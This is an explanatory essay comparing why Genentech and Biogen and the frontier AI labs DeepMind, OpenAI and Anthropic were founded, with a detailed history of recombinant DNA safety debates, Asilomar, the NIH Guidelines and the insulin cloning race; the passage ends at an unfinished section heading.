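# Why the first biotech firms and the frontier AI labs were founded, and what became of their purposes

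## What is being compared?

Genentech (1976) and Biogen (1978) were among the first companies to build a business on recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining DNA from different sources. When they put it into a living cell, the cell copies it and may make the protein it codes for. DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) are frontier AI labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

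In both fields, some of the people closest to the work said publicly that it might be dangerous. University biologists debated the hazards of recombinant DNA, and held back some of their own experiments, before Genentech existed. The AI founders already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic when they set up organisations to build it. The main question here is whether founding motive explains conduct, and in particular whether companies founded out of worry behave more cautiously than those founded to pursue a commercial opportunity. Competition, regulation and the nature of the hazard are the rival explanations.

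### How recombinant DNA works

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for one protein. Moving a gene between species takes a tool to cut DNA, a carrier for the cut piece and a cell to receive it. There is a plain account of the procedure in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). (NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the US government's main funder of medical research.) In outline:

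1. The biologist extracts a carrier, or vector, from a bacterium. This is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself separately from the chromosome.
2. A restriction enzyme cuts the ring open. It also cuts the foreign DNA, which can come from any living species, into fragments. Bacteria make these enzymes to chop up the DNA of invading viruses.
3. Some restriction enzymes leave one strand hanging past the other at the cut. These "sticky ends" pair with matching ends on other fragments, so a piece of toad DNA can settle into the bacterial ring. Another enzyme, ligase, seals the joins.
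4. The biologist puts the new ring into a host cell, usually of the species that supplied the vector, and picks out the cells that took up the fragment of interest. As they divide, their descendants inherit copies.

Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends, while Stanley Cohen at Stanford was working out how to use plasmids to carry genes. UCSF traces their partnership to a conversation in Honolulu in November 1972. By the summer of 1973, they had put a plasmid with a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, where the plasmid copied itself and the gene still worked, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

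The commercial idea was that if bacteria could read a human gene, a vat of them could make a human protein such as insulin, which manufacturers then had to extract from pig pancreases. But in August 1976 NIH still judged that, by and large, nobody had shown bacteria accurately reading genes from complex organisms, so Genentech's founders were betting on a step that might not work.

### Why it alarmed its inventors

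*E. coli* was the standard laboratory bacterium because it grows fast and is hardy. Other strains live in the human gut, and *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that can make cultured human cells cancerous, to carry genes. Peterson (2010) writes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that Berg and his student Janet Mertz wanted to test whether *E. coli* would take up SV40 genes. The National Library of Medicine says Berg did not plan to put them into bacteria deliberately. Either way, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that tumour genes might get into a bacterium that can live in people. Berg could not say for certain that his staff were safe, and he put the work aside.

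The warning came from outside Berg's group, and the training of early workers in the field helps explain why. Norman Zinder, a microbiologist whom Peterson quotes, recalled that most of them had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the ordinary procedures for avoiding infection. Peterson lists eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973, including the spread of antibiotic resistance, bacteria that make harmful proteins, new plant diseases and new hybrid viruses.

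All of this was conjecture, and in 1976 NIH knew of no case in which recombinant DNA had produced a hazardous agent. It also had reason to expect that most engineered bacteria would die out, because useless foreign genes slow a cell's growth. In NIH's example, a new organism that makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival falls to one in a million after 207 generations, or a little over a week at one division an hour. The argument fails when the new gene helps its carrier, as a gene for antibiotic resistance does wherever people use the antibiotic.

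### The letter, Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In June 1973 Boyer described his enzyme at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, which was closed to the public, and another participant remarked that biologists could now put together any DNAs they wanted. The participants agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

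The group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. The group asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a plasmid. The moratorium was partial, because the group asked only for careful thought about splicing animal DNA into plasmids, a much larger class of work. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer.

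Boyer and Cohen both signed the call for a pause. Less than two years later Boyer co-founded Genentech, so the people who called for the pause overlapped with the people who started the industry.

The pause was voluntary, and the National Library of Medicine describes it as universally observed. At least one business went along with it. Peterson reports that a supplier of restriction enzymes shipped them with a printed notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred experiments.

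About 150 people met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most work should resume. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) based their advice on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four grades, from minimal to high risk, and recommended host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted some experiments to wait, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes and those using cultures of more than 10 litres whose products might do harm. They also warned that serious problems might arise once companies used the method on a large scale.

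An NIH committee then spent more than a year turning the Asilomar advice into rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, insisted on a public hearing before issuing them. He recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many resented that decision. He issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the recommendations they replaced.

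*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two standards that every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had to meet. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed and isolated facility. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain, to EK3. From EK2 upwards, no more than about one in 100 million of the engineered organisms could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The Guidelines also ruled out six classes of experiment, including the deliberate release of any engineered organism.

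Who wrote the Guidelines and whom they bound both matter for the comparison. Of the 14 committee members whom Singer lists, nine held university or college posts and none worked for a company. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the original version bound only research that NIH supported. NIH could withdraw a grant, but it had no such power over a private firm that took none of its money.

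The rules also loosened as evidence came in. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, nearly 90 percent of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt about ten years after Asilomar, because many of the early fears had turned out wrong or exaggerated. Biologists could learn this by running many small, contained experiments. It is much less clear whether AI developers can learn about the hazard of their own work in the same way.

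### What a frontier AI lab is, and why companies lead

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers use enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust those numbers until the model performs well. Performance has tended to improve with more parameters, more data and more computing power, so whoever can pay for the most chips has an advantage.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a training run as the value the hardware lost during the run plus the energy, since chips remain useful afterward. By that measure, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million. The barrier to entry was higher than that, because somebody first had to buy the hardware, which the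 paper estimates at $800 million for GPT-4. Companies also had to pay staff, who accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost, including equity, in the four models the researchers examined closely. Their data end in 2023, and if the trend they found continued, a single run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Recombinant DNA was nothing like this. NIH called the method simple and inexpensive, and a university laboratory on a government grant could work at the front of the field. Of the 143 scientists who signed up for the 1973 Gordon Conference, eight came from private industry. For 2025, by contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributed 87 of 95 notable AI models to industry and one to academia. (The list of models is a curated selection by the research group Epoch AI, so the exact ratio deserves less trust than its size.)

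Recombinant DNA was therefore *academic-first*, because universities did the leading work when scientists first debated the hazards, while frontier AI is *industry-first*, because companies did. The second label is rougher, since Stanford HAI shows industry's share growing steadily over the past decade. DeepMind started when universities still counted for much more, whereas Anthropic entered a field that companies already led. The distinction matters in practice because NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could attach conditions to the money, and no single public funder has ever had that power over the frontier labs.

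### The five companies at their founding

| Company | Year | Founders' occupations | First money | Stated purpose | Who set safety norms at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech | 1976 | A biochemistry professor and a venture capitalist | Venture capital | Make useful products, medicines above all, with recombinant DNA | NIH, on the advice of mostly academic scientists |
| Biogen | 1978 | University molecular biologists from the US and Europe, with venture investors | Venture capital, including money from the nickel producer Inco | Turn academic work on recombinant DNA into products | NIH in the US, national bodies in Europe |
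| DeepMind | 2010 | A neuroscientist and former game designer, a machine-learning researcher and a social entrepreneur | Private technology investors | "Solve intelligence", then use it to solve other problems | No public body; researchers and companies, informally |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Technology investors and executives, with machine-learning researchers | Donations and pledges to a nonprofit | Advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole | No public body; researchers and companies, informally |
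| Anthropic | 2021 | Researchers and managers who had left OpenAI | Private investors | Build reliable AI systems for humanity's long-term benefit | Mainly the labs themselves |

Scientists helped found all five, but the two groups differ in the last two columns. The biotech firms had commercial aims and entered a field with public safety rules, even if those rules did not formally bind them. The AI labs claimed a purpose beyond profit and entered a field with almost no rules.

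Two devices have since partly filled that space. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Directors may give up some profit for that purpose, but the form sets no amount, and in Delaware, where such companies usually incorporate, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The lab names a capability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. This resembles the Asilomar principle of matching containment to risk, except that the company writes the framework itself and can change it.

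### Yardsticks for openness and for mission survival

People praise companies for being "responsible" or "true to their mission" without agreeing on what would count. The tests that follow were made for this comparison, and no law or standards body uses them.

*Openness to governance* is how far a company lets outsiders see and constrain what it does. It has four tests:

1. Disclosure: does the company publish what it knows about the hazards of its work, including test results and accidents that embarrass it? Giving away the technology itself is a separate matter.
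2. Outside inspection: can people it does not control examine the work and report what they find?
3. Support for binding rules: does it back rules that a public authority could enforce against it, in its lobbying as well as in its speeches?
4. Acceptance of costly decisions: when outsiders decide something that loses it money, does it comply?

The fourth test is the most informative and the hardest to apply. A company can publish reports and endorse regulation without giving up much. But if nobody has ever asked it to give up anything valuable, it has neither passed nor failed the test.

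*Mission survival* concerns whether a company's founding mission, the purpose beyond profit that its founders stated, is still alive. For the mission to survive, the stated purpose must persist, the bodies that guard it must keep their power, and the company must keep making sacrifices for it. A sentence in a charter is easy to keep, and a board can go on meeting long after it has lost the power to overrule anyone. Without strong guardians, the sacrifices may last only as long as the current chief executive wants them to. The common way for a mission to fail is mission drift, a gradual shift in conduct away from the stated purpose, usually towards revenue, in which no single decision need look like a betrayal.

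The openness tests apply to all five companies, but the mission tests hardly apply to Genentech and Biogen, because a firm founded to sell medicines does not abandon its purpose by pursuing sales. The AI labs adopted purposes that could conflict with making money, so if one of them drifted from its purpose, that would not show that its founders were any less sincere than Boyer.

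## Why were Genentech and Biogen founded?

The idea that bacteria could manufacture human proteins predates both companies. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a Stanford biochemistry graduate student, proposed joining genes from different sources so that the host cells would mass-produce substances such as human hormones, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Boyer and Cohen designed their method for basic research, but Hughes (2011), in *Genentech*, writes that they immediately foresaw using it to make insulin and growth hormone. The company's claim that nobody had yet recognised what the technique might produce therefore gives its founders too much credit.

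Still, nobody had built a company on recombinant DNA. Three partners founded Cetus in California in 1971, but the firm worked on antibiotics and chemical feedstocks and took up recombinant DNA only after Genentech existed (Harris, 2024, *In Pursuit of Unicorns*).

### How Genentech started

Robert Swanson was a venture capitalist in his late twenties who had read about recombinant DNA and thought it could make money. He telephoned Boyer and asked for a meeting. Boyer agreed to ten minutes, and they talked for about three hours, partly in a San Francisco bar.

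Accounts differ on when the meeting took place and whether Swanson had a job at the time. Harris dates it to mid-1975, while Dorey (1999), a lawyer who had led a Bay Area bioscience association, dates it to January 1976. Kleiner Perkins' *Pioneering medical breakthroughs with biotechnology* describes Swanson as a young partner at the venture capital firm, scouting for investments. Harris says the firm had already let him go and he was out of work. If so, he needed a business of his own rather than another deal for his employer.

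Swanson and Boyer each put in $500 and incorporated Genentech on 7 April 1976. Thomas Perkins of Kleiner Perkins then invested $100,000 for a quarter of the company, valuing it at $400,000, and he and his partner Eugene Kleiner joined the board. NIH issued its Guidelines eleven weeks after the incorporation, but they did not bind private firms, so the founders had little to gain by rushing to start before the rules came out.

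Swanson's original business plan is the best evidence of what Genentech was for. Genentech's lawyer, Thomas Kiley, said in an interview with the Life Sciences Foundation (*Thomas Kiley*, 2013) that the plan's only objective was for Genentech to make human insulin with recombinant DNA and sell it itself. Genentech's *Proof of Concept* confirms that Swanson had insulin in mind from the start and chose it with its market in mind. Eli Lilly dominated North American sales and was operating under a consent decree, which settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had monopolised insulin.

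### From somatostatin to insulin

Swanson arranged for two institutions to do the first experiments. The City of Hope National Medical Center in California would make the DNA, and Boyer's university laboratory would get bacteria to read it. The City of Hope scientists, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, insisted on starting with somatostatin, a hormone that Kiley puts at about a third the size of insulin. Somatostatin is a single chain, whereas insulin consists of two chains that sulphur links hold together. It also had no market, which disappointed Swanson, but he gave way. Kiley's account of the work runs roughly like this:

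1. Itakura's side built the gene chemically instead of extracting it from human cells. The genetic code often has several three-letter "words", or codons, for the same building block of a protein, and Itakura picked the ones he thought bacteria were most used to.
2. Boyer's laboratory put the gene into bacteria under the control of the bacteria's own regulatory DNA, so that the cell would treat it as one of its own genes.
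3. The first attempt failed. Either the bacteria did not make the hormone or they broke it down as fast as they made it.
4. Riggs suggested attaching the hormone to beta-galactosidase, a bacterial protein, through a linker that the scientists could cut afterwards to release the hormone.

It worked, and NHGRI's *1976*, a short history by the US genome research institute, dates this first human protein made in a bacterium to 1977. The year before, NIH had expressed doubt that bacteria could read such genes accurately. The result largely answered that doubt, at least for a small gene that chemists had built. Genentech announced human insulin in September 1978, and the drug reached the market in 1982.

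Riggs and Itakura had already proposed the basic idea in an NIH grant application. The science therefore came out of academic research, while Genentech supplied money and a commercial target and had a claim on the results. Under its agreement with City of Hope, the company owned any patents on what the hospital's scientists invented. The University of California kept the patents on its part of the work and received a royalty.

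Swanson gave up his plan to sell insulin himself because Genentech would have needed a factory, approval from the Food and Drug Administration and a very large sales force, which together cost more than its venture investors could provide. Genentech licensed insulin to Lilly instead and used Lilly's payments to avoid selling more equity to investors. At about the same time, it signed a deal on human growth hormone with the Swedish company KabiGen, in which Swanson insisted on keeping the North American market. Kleiner Perkins presents the Lilly partnership as a breakthrough in business models, but Kiley says Genentech settled for it because the original plan was too expensive.

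Nobody yet knew whether the US Patent Office would grant patents on engineered microbes, so Kiley and Swanson treated the bacterium as a small factory that Lilly would buy in instalments. Lilly would pay royalties for twenty years whether or not the office granted a patent.

Kiley also believes that the controversy over the hazards of gene splicing helped Genentech succeed, because it made many large drug companies hold back and left a start-up free to take the easiest products. That is one insider's opinion, but it fits the fact that the large firms had the capital Genentech lacked and still did not make those products first. If he is right, the public alarm that Boyer had helped to raise also protected Genentech from its strongest potential competitors.

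Genentech sold shares to the public on 14 October 1980 and raised $35 million. The share price rose from $35 to $88 within the hour and settled at $56, according to Harris. Genentech's first drug would not reach patients for another two years.

### Biogen, a company of professors

Biogen began with a group of established scientists, unlike Genentech, which began with one professor and an outsider with a plan. Harris lists Biogen's scientific founders as Walter Gilbert of Harvard, Phillip Sharp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Charles Weissmann of Zürich, Bernard Mach of Geneva, Kenneth Murray of Edinburgh and Heinz Schaller of Heidelberg. The venture investors were Ray Schaefer, who knew Gilbert and Sharp personally, and Daniel Adams, who ran venture capital at the nickel producer Inco. Adams had already invested in Cetus and Genentech.

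Biogen's founders set the company up in 1978 with its headquarters in Geneva. At first it had no laboratories of its own, and most of the early cloning took place in the university laboratories of its European founders and their collaborators. Using these laboratories was cheaper than building new ones. Harris blames the moratorium on genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because by Harris's own account the city had lifted the moratorium in 1977, the year before Biogen was founded.

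By early 1981 Biogen's corporate investors were Inco, the chemical company Monsanto and the drug maker Schering-Plough. Rosenberg (1981), in *U.S. Biogen Operations Set for Fall*, reported that Biogen's American arm would concentrate on industrial work mainly because of these investors. It planned to develop industrial chemicals for Monsanto and was negotiating to produce ethanol from corn waste and to develop food additives. Robert Fildes, who ran the American arm, also saw possibilities in disease-resistant crops. The Geneva operation was meanwhile making small quantities of interferon, a human protein that acts against viruses.

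Gilbert was the best-known of the group. He joined Biogen's founding scientific advisory board in 1978 (Dick and Jones, 2017, *The commercialization of molecular biology*). His reputation helped the company recruit leading scientists on both sides of the Atlantic, and his example encouraged colleagues to go into business themselves. In 1980 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Frederick Sanger and Paul Berg, the organiser of the moratorium letter. He then left Harvard to run Biogen, an unusual step for a scientist of his standing. Ajmera's *Conversations with Maya* dates his time as chief executive from 1981.

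### What colleagues objected to

Some biologists worried about commerce before the first biotech firms were founded. Yi describes Science for the People, a group of Boston-area scientists with roots in the civil rights and anti-war movements, who asked whether companies would exploit living things for profit. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, while the voluntary moratorium was still in force and three months before Asilomar. Stanford's own biochemists, who had done some of the work that led up to the method, criticized the application and forced Cohen and the university to defend it.

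At the University of California, San Francisco, the criticism was more personal. Harris describes political sensitivity and jealousy over Boyer's ties to Genentech, especially among faculty who later went into ventures of their own. Boyer sat on the company's board, and the hostility persisted even though he deliberately kept his university laboratory apart from its research. This may be partly because the two had not always been separate, since the bacterial half of the somatostatin project was done in his university laboratory. When the project succeeded, the University of California official in charge of licensing was dismayed to find nobody from the university among the inventors. Kiley, who was working for Genentech, had decided who the inventors were. The university later had a patent lawyer check the paperwork, then dropped the matter.

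Harvard considered taking a role in a company built around its molecular biologist Mark Ptashne but decided against it. Ptashne went ahead without the university. In early 1981, he was chairing his department while serving as scientific adviser to the start-up Genetics Institute, according to Rosenberg.

These objections were mostly about credit, ownership and the openness of university science. Yi finds that by the late 1970s, such complaints and irritation at regulation itself were increasingly overshadowing earlier worries about safety. One scientist who attended Asilomar later regretted that the meeting had done little about the effect of big business on universities and society.

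The scientists who founded companies shared some of the distrust. In a talk at Bentley University, Sharp recalled that Biogen's scientists did not trust the business side, and he partly blamed this for the company's early troubles. Genentech dealt with academic suspicion by promising its researchers they could publish their results. Kleiner Perkins credits this promise with attracting many leading academics.

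### Were the founders driven by profit?

The label fits the companies better than it fits some of their founders. It fits Swanson well, since he chose a product for its market and was disappointed when the scientists wanted to begin with somatostatin, a hormone that nobody would buy. He agreed because it was the easier experiment.

Boyer's motives were more mixed. In DNA Learning Center's *The meeting that started the first biotech company, Herbert Boyer*, he says he did not know what a venture capitalist was, but became interested when Swanson mentioned having money, because "laboratories always needed money". That sounds like a professor looking for research funds that did not depend on a grant, but Boyer was explaining why he agreed to a meeting, a smaller decision than founding a company. According to Hughes, Boyer was also influenced by his father, who used to ask him when he was a young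 researcher what good his work was. Boyer joked that it would cure the common cold, but the question made him think about practical uses.

Sharp gives the clearest statement of a public purpose. He said that the technology could change society but "it was all academic", so he and his colleagues had to move it into the private sector. This purpose explains Biogen's plans for ethanol and food additives better than a wish to make medicines would, because any use of the technology would serve it. He was also frank about the money, telling MIT News about interferon, "We knew this was of great financial importance."

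Gilbert's reasons for helping to found Biogen are harder to establish. By 1981 the company was paying for some of his work on human proteins, and it was supporting Sharp's research too. For both men, Biogen was partly a new source of research money, much as Boyer had hoped Swanson would be.

*Proof of Concept* describes Genentech's original goal as a business that would produce "vital new medicines". The phrase comes from the company's later publicity and doesn't fit insulin well. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs, and Kiley calls the human version about as close to a commodity as a drug can be. Patients could still gain from a better product, but Swanson's interest in the market, not that gain, explains why insulin came first.

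Biogen's long wait for revenue does not rule out a profit motive, because the founders of a biotech company could become rich before it had significant sales, as Genentech's first day of trading had shown. Biogen was losing more than $20 million a year in 1986 and had no significant sales until 1990. Sharp himself credits Wall Street with the patience, since it was willing to fund companies that would make no profit for ten years.

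"Profit-driven" therefore fairly describes Genentech's business plan and Biogen's choice of projects, but it leaves out some of the scientists' motives. They wanted research money and practical results as well as profit. Since a successful company would provide all three, their choices cannot show which mattered most.

### Did anyone found a company for the sake of safety?

Boyer's signature on the moratorium letter shows he took the hazards seriously, but founding Genentech did not contradict the letter. Putting a hormone gene into a plasmid fell under its milder request for careful thought, and Asilomar had already replaced the moratorium by the time Boyer met Swanson.

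Gilbert has a weaker claim to the same record. In *Oral History Interview with Walter Gilbert* (Karasik, 2012), he recalls that "we" at a Gordon Conference wrote to ask NIH to review recombinant DNA. He was unsure of the details, and the interviewer supplied the year 1974, but the conference that discussed the hazards met in 1973. At most, this makes him one of many participants who supported the request.

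Neither man is on record as having made this concern part of his company's purpose. No known founding document gives safety as a reason for starting Genentech or Biogen. Kiley mentioned only insulin when he described Genentech's plan, and Sharp explained Biogen as a way to get the technology into use. Kiley and Sharp were speaking decades later and had been invited to talk about patents and business, so their silence is poor evidence that the founders never discussed hazards. It is better evidence that reducing hazards was not the point of either company, because founders with that purpose would have been eager to mention it.

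Stanford came closest to making a safety argument for going commercial. It defended its patent by claiming that owning the technique would help it control how others used it, and so enforce biosafety. Yi is unconvinced, writing that the races to clone valuable genes after Asilomar offer little evidence that anyone was effectively regulating the technique's use.

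## How did the early biotech firms respond to safety rules?

The NIH Guidelines were a condition of grants, so they did not bind private firms that took none. The US Department of Commerce explained in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that no existing statute let the government impose them on such firms either. The firms therefore mostly chose for themselves what to do about safety between 1976 and 1982. This makes their record more revealing than one of mere compliance, but also less complete, because nobody was responsible for checking on them.

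In a January 1977 order, the Commerce Department tried to encourage compliance by offering to process patents on recombinant DNA inventions up to six months faster if inventors certified that they were following the Guidelines. Inventors could leave out any part of the Guidelines that would make them lose trade secrets or patent rights. Some people thought this officially exempted companies from a requirement, but companies had never been subject to it. NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) reports that members of Congress were concerned, and that Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked Commerce to withdraw the order while federal agencies reviewed it.

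### The bills of 1977

Many people in Washington wanted a law instead. A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that only new legislation could extend the same standards to everyone. Senator Dale Bumpers had introduced a bill in February, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's version on 1 April. The NIH official Bernard Talbot counts 16 bills that year (Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983), while Fredrickson counts 12.

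Several of the bills would have made a company disclose its plans to a federal agency. Depending on the bill, it would have had to get a licence for its laboratory, register its experiments, admit inspectors or file reports. Fredrickson also mentions heavy penalties. An early draft of Kennedy's bill would even have given the government ownership of recombinant DNA inventions, although he dropped that from later versions. A company like Genentech could hardly have accepted that provision, because its investors were betting on what it might come to own.

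University scientists led the opposition to legislation, even though the Guidelines already bound most of them. A statute would have added penalties and been harder to revise than NIH's own rules. On 23 February 1977, NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including the penalties. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a spirited lobbying effort by scientists, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology.

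When NIH asked for views in 1976, company respondents had reservations about making compliance a condition of patent licences, but most said they could accept it. A number of them added that legislation or some other form of regulation would eventually be necessary. Their answers are weak evidence about start-ups, because NIH had written to established firms, such as Abbott and General Electric, which had income from other businesses. On support for binding rules, the third of the four tests of openness, these firms expected a law and were prepared to tolerate one, which is weaker support than campaigning for it.

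More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. The bills' supporters disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether a federal law should stop towns from setting stricter rules. Meanwhile, recombinant DNA research had begun to seem less dangerous. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

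Cook-Deegan gives two further reasons. NIH had added nonscientists to its advisory committee, and scientists had begun to announce that they had cloned useful genes, which drew attention to the benefits. The laboratory that announced it had cloned the rat insulin gene had broken the Guidelines in the process, but Congress did not know that yet. Cook-Deegan thinks the legislation might have turned out differently if the news had come out that spring.

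### How a safety filing could cost a patent

The companies' most specific objection was to the paperwork. Eli Lilly's general patent counsel set it out in May 1977 (Whale, *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*). His argument runs as follows:

1. A bill requires the company to describe an experiment to a federal agency before starting it.
2. The description goes into the agency's files. It may also reach outside advisers, and members of the local safety committee who do not work for the company.
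3. A competitor asks for the file under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act allows an agency to withhold trade secrets but does not oblige it to, and the agency has ten days to decide.
4. If the agency releases the file, the release can count as publication. In many countries, an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent cannot get one.
5. US law gives the inventor a year after publication to file. But here the year could start before the experiment has, and it may run out before the company has anything to patent.

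Whale cited a case in which a court had refused to enforce an agency's promise of confidentiality. He also cited a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who thought that about 90 percent of requests for FDA documents were industrial espionage. Whale was arguing for his employer, but the Commerce Department described the same problem. It added that the one-year limit could push companies to rush their research.

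Universities had the same problem, because they attracted companies by offering to license their patents. They were arguably worse off, since one court had ruled that a noncommercial scientist's research design was not a trade secret.

The objection was valid, but it applied only to disclosure. A company could follow the safety rules by working in a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria, without revealing anything. To address the concern about disclosure, Whale asked Congress to list the kinds of information that agencies must keep confidential, with an exception for public health, and Commerce suggested separate guidelines for private research. With either measure in place, a company would have needed a better reason to refuse to show NIH its plans.

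### Plans sent to NIH by choice

In January 1980, NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies to its Guidelines as Part VI, "Voluntary Compliance". A company could register experiments, ask what the rules meant and have NIH certify new combinations of host cell and vector. It could also submit the membership of its biosafety committee, the local body that reviews experiments, for NIH to check against the Guidelines. Part VI specified how NIH would protect confidential information, although Fredrickson had acknowledged limits to what NIH could protect. By mid-1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Talbot gives no total for the industry, so the share that did not register is unknown.

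The rule that mattered most to companies limited the volume of cultures. A firm that wants to sell insulin needs tanks rather than the flasks used in university research, and a larger culture contains more organisms that could escape. Under the 1978 Guidelines, certain experiments above ten litres needed the NIH director's approval. Companies submitted proposals to exceed the limit even though it did not bind them. NIH's advisory committee studied the proposals, and NIH approved projects to make interferon and three hormones (insulin, somatostatin and growth hormone) in large volumes. Its recommendations on physical containment for work at this scale came out in April 1980. Work on insulin had begun before any federal guidelines for large-scale work existed, according to Johnson's *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983).

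LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, calls its role towards companies "quasi-regulatory" in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He names Genentech and Lilly among the firms that voluntarily submitted proposals. The committee had met in public until then, but now its members had to decide whether to close its meetings when they discussed a company's confidential information.

That eased the trade-secret problem but reduced openness. People outside the companies' control could examine their plans but could not always report what they had read, and reading a plan is a weaker check than inspecting a factory. The firms that took part therefore accepted real but limited disclosure and outside inspection. They also benefited, because the committee helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the manufacturing plant, a result that pleased Fredrickson.

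### The race to clone insulin

The race to make insulin shows how the safety rules worked when people were in a hurry. Genentech and its partners at City of Hope were competing with Gilbert's team at Harvard and a group at UCSF.

City of Hope built the human gene from chemicals, as it had for somatostatin. The 1976 Guidelines set containment largely by where the DNA came from. DNA from human cells required some of the strictest containment, partly because a fragment might carry something unknown, such as a dormant virus. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence its makers chose, so Genentech could work under lighter containment than a team that started from human tissue.

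Making the gene chemically did not remove every hazard. A bacterium that made a human hormone and could settle in someone's gut would pose the same hazard however the gene had been made. Still, there is little reason to think Genentech chose the method to avoid the rules, since the City of Hope scientists already preferred it for scientific reasons.

Gilbert's team copied the natural gene, starting with the rat's. The city of Cambridge had suspended P3 and P4 research for several months beginning in 1976, which probably slowed the work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer than the Californians on similar experiments. For the human gene, Gilbert's team needed a P4 laboratory, and in September 1978 it borrowed one at Porton Down, a British government site known for its work on biological weapons. The team ended up with the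 rat gene again, because rat DNA had contaminated its material. Genentech announced that it had produced human insulin the same month.

The UCSF group was also trying to clone the rat gene, and it had the best tool, a plasmid called pBR322 designed by two postdoctoral researchers in Boyer's laboratory. The plasmid made cloning easier, and the researchers expected it to pass less readily from one bacterium to another. But scientists could not use a new plasmid until the NIH director had certified it. In mid-January 1977 the NIH committee gave pBR322 provisional approval and asked for more data. Boyer phoned the news to his laboratory, where a colleague phoned Axel Ullrich, and Ullrich started cloning.

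Ullrich had been in the United States for six months and later testified that he had not known approval and certification were different. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF postdoc, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

On 4 February, the insulin group learned at a laboratory meeting that the plasmid had no certificate. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 1 March, an NIH official confirmed the problem to Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory. The next day, Ullrich established that he had the insulin gene, which Cook-Deegan calls the first mammalian gene cloned.

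William Rutter, who chaired the department, then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, who had chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines. Rutter later testified that they agreed the group would destroy the clones and decided against a formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified a different plasmid on 18 April, and three weeks later the group submitted a paper saying it had cloned the gene in that plasmid.

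Rutter and Goodman did not mention the breach at their press conference on 23 May. The reporter Nicholas Wade made it public in *Science* on 30 September. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently first heard of it when Wade phoned him for comment.

The group's breach of the rules put nobody in danger. The plasmid it had used, pBR322, was safer than the one it switched to. Test results that May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July.

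### Rivalry or money?

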